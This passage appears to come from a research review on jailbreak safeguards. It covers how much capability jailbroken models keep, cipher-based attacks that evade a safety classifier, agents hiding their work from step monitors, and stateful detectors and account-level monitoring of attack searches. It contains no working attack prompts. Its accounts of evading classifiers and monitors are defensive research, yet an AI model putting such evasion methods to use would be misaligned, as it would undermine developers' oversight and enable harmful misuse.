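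### Why some jailbreaks have almost no tax

Three of the eight attacks that Nikolić and colleagues tested left accuracy almost unchanged in both maths and biology. Jailbreaking therefore does not inherently make answers worse, as it would if refusal training damaged a model's knowledge or if overriding refusal disrupted its reasoning. The losses under the other five attacks must come from what those attacks did to the prompt. Slow growth is likewise not inherent in streptomycin resistance, which one *Salmonella* mutation provides with no measurable loss of fitness.

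However, these three attacks would have had limited use against a commercial chatbot. One cancelled the instruction to refuse, so it suited only models that refused because of such an instruction. Another retrained the model, which most chatbot users cannot do. The third needed only a prompt but worked less than 20% of the time on the biology questions. Better evidence about commercial models comes from *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better on 20 harmless chemistry tasks with a jailbreak than with a similar ordinary prompt.

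### Losses in newer Claude models

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic measured the loss of ability in five newer models. Most of their 28 jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked Anthropic's own safeguards, whereas earlier studies relied mainly on attacks from academic papers. The team used five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, as a stand-in for harmful requests.

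The table shows the average share of normal accuracy that each model lost, calculated from the published scores. GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions that require a lot of reasoning, WMDP Bio mostly tests recall, and CloningScenarios covers multi-step laboratory work with DNA. Opus 4.6 appears twice because the researchers also tested it at maximum thinking effort, which makes it reason at length before answering.

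| Model | All five tests | GPQA Diamond | WMDP Bio | CloningScenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33.1% | 39% | 33% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4 | 24.3% | 27% | 14% | 30% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 18.6% | 24% | 10% | 27% |
| Opus 4.5 | 11.8% | 18% | 7% | 17% |
| Opus 4.6 | 11.4% | 17% | 6% | 17% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 7.7% | 6% | 2% | 25% |

CloningScenarios accounts for most of the remaining loss in the last row, which would average about 3.5% without it. Thinking longer raised the model's normal accuracy on this test from 75.8% to 97.0%, but its jailbroken accuracy only from 62.7% to 73.2%, so the tax went up. The published scores fit a test of only 33 questions, so one question changes the normal accuracy by three percentage points, and the 25% tax is a rough figure.

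No comparable measurements seem to be available for later models such as Claude Fable 5. Zhu and colleagues expect future models to keep even more of their ability when jailbroken.

### Why more capable models lose less

Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 disguise the request in a cipher that the model must decode before it can answer. Weaker models often fail at this step. Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three of the models and found that decoding success correlated strongly with performance on the questions (r = 0.79). Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, although a few jailbreaks remained difficult for every model. Jailbreaks without a cipher generally reduced accuracy much more for Haiku 4.5 than for Sonnet 4 and its successors.

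Models also tended to lose more accuracy when a jailbreak added more text. The rank correlation was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match. This held for jailbreaks with and without ciphers.

Perplexity was a poor predictor of lost accuracy (see section 6). The rank correlation was −0.25, or 0.13 after controlling for length, and neither figure was statistically significant. Some of the longest jailbreaks consist of repetitive symbols that are easy to predict, so they have low perplexity even though they are hard to decode.

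### Why the two studies disagree about model size

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger models did not lose less ability when jailbroken, while Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models lost much less. One likely reason is that they tested models of different ability. The largest Llama model normally scored 82.8% on biology questions from WMDP, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest Claude model in the later study, scored 82.2%. The two groups did not ask the questions in exactly the same way, but the best model in the earlier study was apparently about as capable in biology as the weakest in the later one. If the loss only begins to shrink above that level, Nikolić and colleagues could not have seen it.

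The attacks also differed in how much of the question they preserved. A cipher preserves all of it, so a model that decodes well enough can recover the question. But if an attack drops a number when it rewords a question, no model can recover that number.

Zhu and colleagues also tried harder to get good answers out of the jailbroken models. They asked each question in ten formats and counted only the format that gave the highest accuracy for each combination of model, jailbreak and test. They chose the best format for the normal model in the same way, so the comparison was fair. No format was best in more than about 20% of the 840 combinations, so using only one would usually have underestimated the jailbroken model's accuracy by several percentage points. More capable models benefited more from formats with several steps, which probably contributed to the difference between models.

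This approach makes sense for estimating what a determined attacker could achieve, but the estimate may be too high. In five of the ten formats, the model saw the answer choices in plain text even if the jailbreak had disguised the question. If the question were harmful, those choices might trigger a classifier.

### Better models and better attacks

The decline from 33.1% to 7.7% required no work from attackers, since the jailbreaks were the same for every model and only the models had improved. A compensatory mutation, by contrast, changes the resistant bacterium. A closer parallel is triazine-resistant pigweed, which grew as well as sensitive pigweed in dim light because the conditions had changed, not the plant.

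This makes the tax a poor long-term protection, because a developer can hardly stop it from shrinking while making models more capable. Even a tax that stayed the same would protect less over time. On GPQA Diamond, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort could lose almost 20% of its normal accuracy and still match an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5. Its average accuracy under the jailbreaks was higher than Sonnet 4.5's normal accuracy on all five tests.

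Attackers can also avoid most of the loss of ability by choosing a different attack. The strongest automated attack that Zhu and colleagues tested reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort by only about 2%. On the three models that Anthropic protects with its safety classifier, 92–100% of harmful exchanges under this attack got past the classifier, and accuracy fell by less than 5%. The evasion rates come from 25 harmful prompts, so the classifier blocked two of them at the 92% rate.

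Other jailbreaks that evaded the classifier reduced accuracy more. One got past it 84% of the time on two of the models, with a 10–14% loss of accuracy. Some complicated ciphers succeeded 52–92% of the time but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. If these had been the only options, a developer might have concluded that an attacker must give up accuracy to get past the classifier.

Zhu and colleagues checked for such a trade-off within the strongest attack by comparing 135 variants from one automated run. Variants that the classifier rated less suspicious did not reduce the model's accuracy more (r = −0.07), so there was no sign of anything like the obfuscation tax. This result comes from one model and one test. The classifier also rated most variants highly suspicious, with only six scoring below 0.7 on its scale from 0 to 1, so the comparison provides limited evidence about the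 most evasive ones.

The attack was optimized to evade the classifier, and it seems to have preserved most of the model's ability as a by-product. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model can still answer well because the attack leaves the question unchanged. An attacker who also selected for accurate answers might reduce the remaining loss.

### Tasks where jailbroken models still do worse

Jailbreaks still harm reasoning more than recall. Zhu and colleagues measured how much reasoning a test requires by comparing each model's normal accuracy when it answered immediately with its accuracy when it could reason first. Reasoning added about 25 percentage points on GPQA Diamond but only one on WMDP Bio. On average across all the models, the jailbreaks lowered accuracy by 21.8% relative to normal on GPQA Diamond and by 12.0% on WMDP Bio.

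A plausible explanation is that a model has less capacity for reasoning when it must also deal with a complicated jailbreak, and that small errors accumulate over many steps. The researchers did not test this explanation. They call the pattern suggestive because there were only five tests, which also differed in other ways, such as question length.

Difficulty alone doesn't seem to matter as much. Nikolić and colleagues compared school maths problems with three levels of competition problems and found that the jailbreak tax didn't generally increase as the problems got harder. The most damaging attack removed more than 80% of the model's accuracy on the hardest problems and an even larger share on the school problems. The two results are compatible, because even a school maths problem usually takes several steps, and a mistake in one step can make the answer wrong.

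Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on longer projects than on single questions. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave biology research tasks to an agent that could delegate work to other agents. The agent ran on a version of Opus 4.6 that its developers had not restricted from answering harmful requests. It scored 58.6% on average without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks reduced this score by an average of 40%, to about 35%, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. The same model had lost 8–15% on the single questions.

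The loss is larger partly because a developer can monitor every step an agent takes. When the researchers disguised only the original request, the agent decoded it and did the rest of the work in plain text, which a monitor could easily have read. So they tried to keep the agent's work disguised throughout. Zhu and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues (2025), who found that models reason poorly in a cipher even when they can translate it accurately.

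The 40% figure could be too low, because the agent kept its work disguised in only 27.5–76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher, and might have lost more ability if it had disguised every turn. It could also be too high, because the researchers had adapted the jailbreaks to agents only roughly. The strongest attack on single questions did much worse on agents, apparently because it interfered with the agent's instructions, and a skilled attacker might be able to avoid that problem. An earlier test, AgentHarm, found little loss of ability in jailbroken agents, but Nikolić and colleagues point out that it used only one jailbreak.

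An attacker has no reason to disguise every step if nobody monitors the steps, so a developer who wants to benefit from the loss of ability has to keep monitoring the agent's work, even if the monitor rarely catches anything.

### Models with altered weights

Someone who downloads a model can remove its safety training by altering its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compared three ways of doing this on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. All the altered models scored close to the maximum for harmfulness, but they differed widely in how much ability they lost. The original Llama model solved 76.9% of a set of school maths problems, two of its altered versions solved about 77%, and the third solved only 2.4%. One of the methods that preserved maths ability also made the models claim to have done impossible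 things and invent facts about things that do not exist. On a test about nonexistent things, the Llama model's error rate rose from 16% to 97%. A little further training reduced this to 2%, while the share of harmful requests it complied with fell only from 81% to 76%. The same training reduced Qwen's error rate less, from 99% to 79%. A defender could therefore not count on this side effect to reveal tampering. Kabir and Tiganj did not repeat the training runs or fully match the training settings between methods, so some of the difference in lost ability may come from those settings.

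### Whether developers should rely on the tax

Developers sometimes write a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to release. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) cited lost ability as part of its evidence, stating that "even successful jailbreaks can substantially degrade model capabilities". Testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an earlier version of the classifier. The answers from their successful jailbreaks were less detailed than an unrestricted model's on seven of the eight questions, and scored about 31% fewer points in total.

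Much of this gap may have causes other than the jailbreaks. Anthropic notes that the testers probably moved on to the next question once they had a passing score. Their successful answers scored on average only about half a point above the pass mark, which is consistent with stopping there. The loss of ability was also only one part of Anthropic's argument, and in its report Anthropic treated jailbreaks that preserve a model's ability as the main threat.

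A year later, Zhu and colleagues advised developers not to rely on a meaningful loss of ability in safety cases for the most capable models. They recommend assuming that a jailbroken model is as useful to an attacker as a normal one, unless tests of the specific model, jailbreak and task show otherwise. Such tests would need to fill gaps in their own study, which covers models from only one company and mostly uses jailbreaks that do not get past current classifiers. Its harmless questions also may not predict losses on harmful ones. Outsiders could help with this testing if they had access to unrestricted versions of leading models, which Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to provide for research.

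When Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 available again in 2026, it published a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is for cybersecurity. One of the four criteria is how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with the tools they already have. A jailbreak scores lower on this criterion if the model gives so many bad answers that only an expert could pick out the good ones.

This differs from the jailbreak tax, which compares a jailbroken model with its own normal performance. A jailbreak with a high tax can still be dangerous if the model remains far ahead of other tools. If the model offers nothing new, even a jailbreak with no tax can be harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been severe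 then. Today it would score zero because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell.

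## Signs left by the search for an attack

An attacker may make thousands of failed attempts before finding a jailbreak that looks harmless. The detectors in earlier sections examine one input or answer at a time, so they can catch only traces in the attack itself. The search for an attack can also leave traces in the developer's record of past requests, including failed versions of the prompt that the attacker cannot delete.

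These records are useful because most attackers cannot see inside the model. They can only send requests, called queries, and see the responses. Each response reveals little, so attackers usually need many queries, which tend to resemble each other or be rejected.

### Comparing images over time

The early detectors of this kind protected image classifiers. A program that attacks a classifier using only the labels it returns typically tries thousands of slightly different versions of one picture. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector that stores each user's recent queries and looks for this pattern. A small neural network converts each image to a list of 256 numbers, and images that look alike get similar lists. The detector measures the average distance from a new image's list to the 50 closest earlier ones, and flags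 the query if that distance is too small. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training photographs if they arrived in random order.

Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but the first averaged 14,720 queries and 288 flags, and the second averaged 325,200 queries and 6,377 flags. The detector needs 50 stored images before it can flag anything, and it clears its memory after each flag, so it can flag at most one query in 51. It flagged both attacks at about that rate. If every flag led to a ban, an attacker would need hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one altered image.

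Chen and colleagues also tested attacks that disguised each query. Some disguises made the attack fail, and the others still caused at least 100 flags on average. Heavier disguises caused more flags than lighter ones because they made the classifier's answers less informative, so the attack needed more queries.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a program of the same name that compares each query with those from all users, so that switching accounts would not help an attacker. The program rounds an image's pixel values, cuts the image into overlapping strips and converts each strip into a number using a one-way function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. It keeps 50 of these numbers as the image's fingerprint. A small change to the image affects few strips, so most of the fingerprint stays the same. A secret random value in the calculation prevents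 attackers from working out the fingerprints themselves.

The table compares the two detectors. Li and colleagues measured the figures in the last two rows, using five attacks on CIFAR-10.

| | Chen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stored for each query | 256 numbers | 50 numbers |
| Compared with | The same user's queries | All users' queries |
| Flags a query if | It is close to 50 earlier ones on average | It shares more than 25 numbers with any earlier one |
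| False alarm rate | 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Response | Ban the account | Reject the query |
| Share of attack queries flagged | 1–2% | 69–99.6% |
| Attacks that still succeeded | 78–100% | 0% |

The comparison assumes that attackers can replace banned accounts freely, which favours Blacklight because Chen and colleagues relied on each new account costing something. Blacklight also detected attacks much sooner. Across four image collections, it first flagged four of the five attacks after two to seven queries and the fifth after 19 to 48.

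### Why similarity was not enough

Li and colleagues called similarity between queries a "fundamental invariant" of these attacks. They argued that an attacker who wants an altered image close to the original must send some similar queries. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) later found that attackers could still defeat detectors that rely on this similarity.

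An attacker may need many related queries, but the queries don't have to look related by the measure the detector uses. The defender can set a stricter threshold, but this causes more false alarms. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) analyses this trade-off mathematically. When one of Blacklight's tests let attackers change images four times as much as usual, the detection rate for two of the five attacks fell to 40%. Requiring only 15 matching numbers instead of 25 raised the rate to 95% for one attack but left it at 40% for the other. It also raised the false alarm rate to 0.74%, or 7,400 rejections per million harmless images.

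Real services could have more false alarms than these tests suggest. Both groups measured false alarms on collections of mostly unrelated photographs, but a real user might upload ten frames from one video. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) notes that harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar, which makes comparing queries one pair at a time unreliable. Newer detectors look for additional patterns. For example, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) also examines how the classifier's outputs change over a series of queries, and includes adaptive attacks in its tests.

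### Counting flags on an account

Failed attempts to jailbreak a language model often trigger a classifier or a refusal. A developer can count these events even if the prompts have nothing else in common. Account-level monitoring counts them for one account, while batch-level monitoring looks for patterns across a large set of requests, which may come from many accounts.

Counting flags also reduces the problem of rare attacks described in section 1. Suppose a classifier flags 0.05% of harmless requests, and a million harmless users each send 1,000 requests. Each user can expect half a false alarm. If false alarms occur independently, the number of harmless users who would lose their accounts depends strongly on how many flags the developer requires for a ban:

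| Flags required for a ban | Harmless users banned per million |
|---|---|
| 1 | 393,000 |
| 3 | 14,400 |
| 5 | 172 |

An attacker whose search involves 100 rejected requests would exceed any of these limits.

In practice, false alarms cluster on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. Google DeepMind's probe wrongly flags 6.7% of harmless security questions, so a security professional who asked 1,000 of them would collect about 67 flags. Besides counting flags, a developer therefore has to find out who the user is or have someone review the account.

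### What AI providers have disclosed

Anthropic and OpenAI both monitor accounts, but they have published more about their policies than about how well the monitoring works. Anthropic investigates patterns of violations and can act against whole accounts. In its safeguards plan, Anthropic describes classifiers that run after the conversation, are more powerful than the real-time ones, and look for both attempted and successful jailbreaks. OpenAI has used automated systems and human reviewers, according to Gizmodo.

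In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute recommended that developers monitor patterns across many interactions, because automated jailbreaks had beaten defenses that judge each interaction separately. The Institute's own search for jailbreaks was flagged repeatedly, and it noted that these flags would probably have got an ordinary account banned.

Anthropic reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. These figures cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, so they don't measure how many jailbreakers it caught. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans in 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000, about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of all bans. The true share of mistaken bans could be higher, because some wrongly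 banned users probably never appealed.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a search that left very clear signs. An AI lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to make Claude reveal its internal reasoning, which the lab wanted as training data. The search resembled one for a jailbreak, although the lab was not seeking harmful answers. Claude rejected the vast majority of the requests, but these thousands of rejections did not stop the lab before it found methods that worked and used them in a larger campaign.

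The same report shows why banning accounts one at a time can fail. Anthropic found that operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly moved to a second group when Anthropic banned the first. Anthropic now tries to trace such activity to an organization and act against all its accounts at once. Many people can also share one account. Anthropic investigated an account belonging to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Flags on such an account could come from one attacker or from several users with one false alarm each.

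### Privacy and storage

A developer can compare requests over time only if someone stores them. Images can be stored as fingerprints, which reveal much less about users than the original pictures do. These can be small, and Blacklight's take up about 2 GB per million queries. But a fingerprint that matches near-copies wouldn't match two differently worded prompts with the same purpose, so monitoring a language model usually requires storing the text itself.

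Business customers often want zero data retention, in which the provider keeps neither prompts nor answers. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but approved customers can have their content left out. Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models on June 9, 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as those that send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. Anthropic would keep prompts and answers for 30 days, allow only approved reviewers to read them in cases such as a safety flag, and record every access.

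Some customers objected to the data retention requirement. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that companies such as Microsoft restricted internal use of the models, and that Anthropic dropped the requirement within three months. The replacement, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, keeps the data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic and send any warnings to the customer, so Anthropic's staff don't need to read the conversations. Until this system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, so Anthropic presumably could not compare their requests over time, although it considers such comparisons necessary.

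OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's earlier safeguards for customers with zero data retention judged each interaction separately. The new system looks for patterns such as repeated probing of safeguards or coordination between accounts. OpenAI learns what kind of activity caused a warning and how serious it is, but not what the user wrote.

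These arrangements may make it harder to find a search spread across several companies, because each company's data stays in its own storage. They also rely on customers to investigate warnings, which makes sense if a criminal has stolen an employee's password but less so if the customer is the attacker. Attackers already take advantage of missing records. According to Anthropic's threat report, a research platform that evaded the company's regional restrictions used a zero-retention service to hide what its users were asking.

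### When there is no search to see

An attacker who develops an attack on a downloaded model leaves no failed attempts on anyone else's servers. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their detector could never catch an altered image made this way, because the first query the target receives may be the finished attack. They suggested combining it with a defense against attacks developed on other models. An attack that works on one model often works on another, but not always, so developing an attack on another model is less reliable than searching on the target itself.

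Someone who copies a published jailbreak doesn't need to search for one. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks gives the maximum discoverability score to any technique that is already public. One person may need thousands of attempts to find a jailbreak that many others then use on their first try. Monitoring can therefore help most before the jailbreak spreads, by revealing the search early enough to stop it or showing the developer which weakness to fix.

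### Whether the need for feedback makes the sign last

Traces of a search are likely to last longer than unnatural wording, which attackers removed by changing their search method. Any search on a protected model needs feedback from the model's responses, and attackers get those only after the developer has received their queries. For example, the attacks that Jain, Hartmann and Li tested almost never succeeded on the first attempt but succeeded much more often over 15 rounds.

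The developer can also influence how much an attacker learns from each query. Chen and colleagues suggested waiting for a random number of further queries before banning an account, so that the attacker can't tell which query caused the ban. With less to learn from, the attacker should have to search longer and leave more traces. An attacker who disguises queries can also end up searching longer and leaving more traces, as the increase in flags under heavier disguises showed.

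However, an attack that needs feedback may not need many queries. Li and colleagues simulated more efficient attacks by keeping only a few queries from each recorded attack. With 50 queries, Blacklight still detected 89–100% of attacks, depending on the method. With 10, it detected 31–100%. Better search methods could therefore weaken this sign without removing it, and 15 rounds with a language model might produce too few flags to distinguish an attacker from a harmless user flagged by chance.

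The failure of the similarity detectors also suggests that the choice of which trace to measure matters. Similar queries are typical of certain search methods, while rejected queries result from testing where a defense fails, which is harder for an attacker to avoid. The lab that tested 12,000 different techniques on Claude might have evaded a detector that looked for near-copies, but it could not have hidden the rejections. Counting rejections is probably the more durable approach, but the evidence is indirect because published adaptive tests have mostly targeted detectors that compare images.

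The sign also remains useful for longer when downloadable models are less like the protected ones. An attacker can practise getting past a model's refusals on a similar downloadable model, but cannot practise against a private classifier without a good copy of it.
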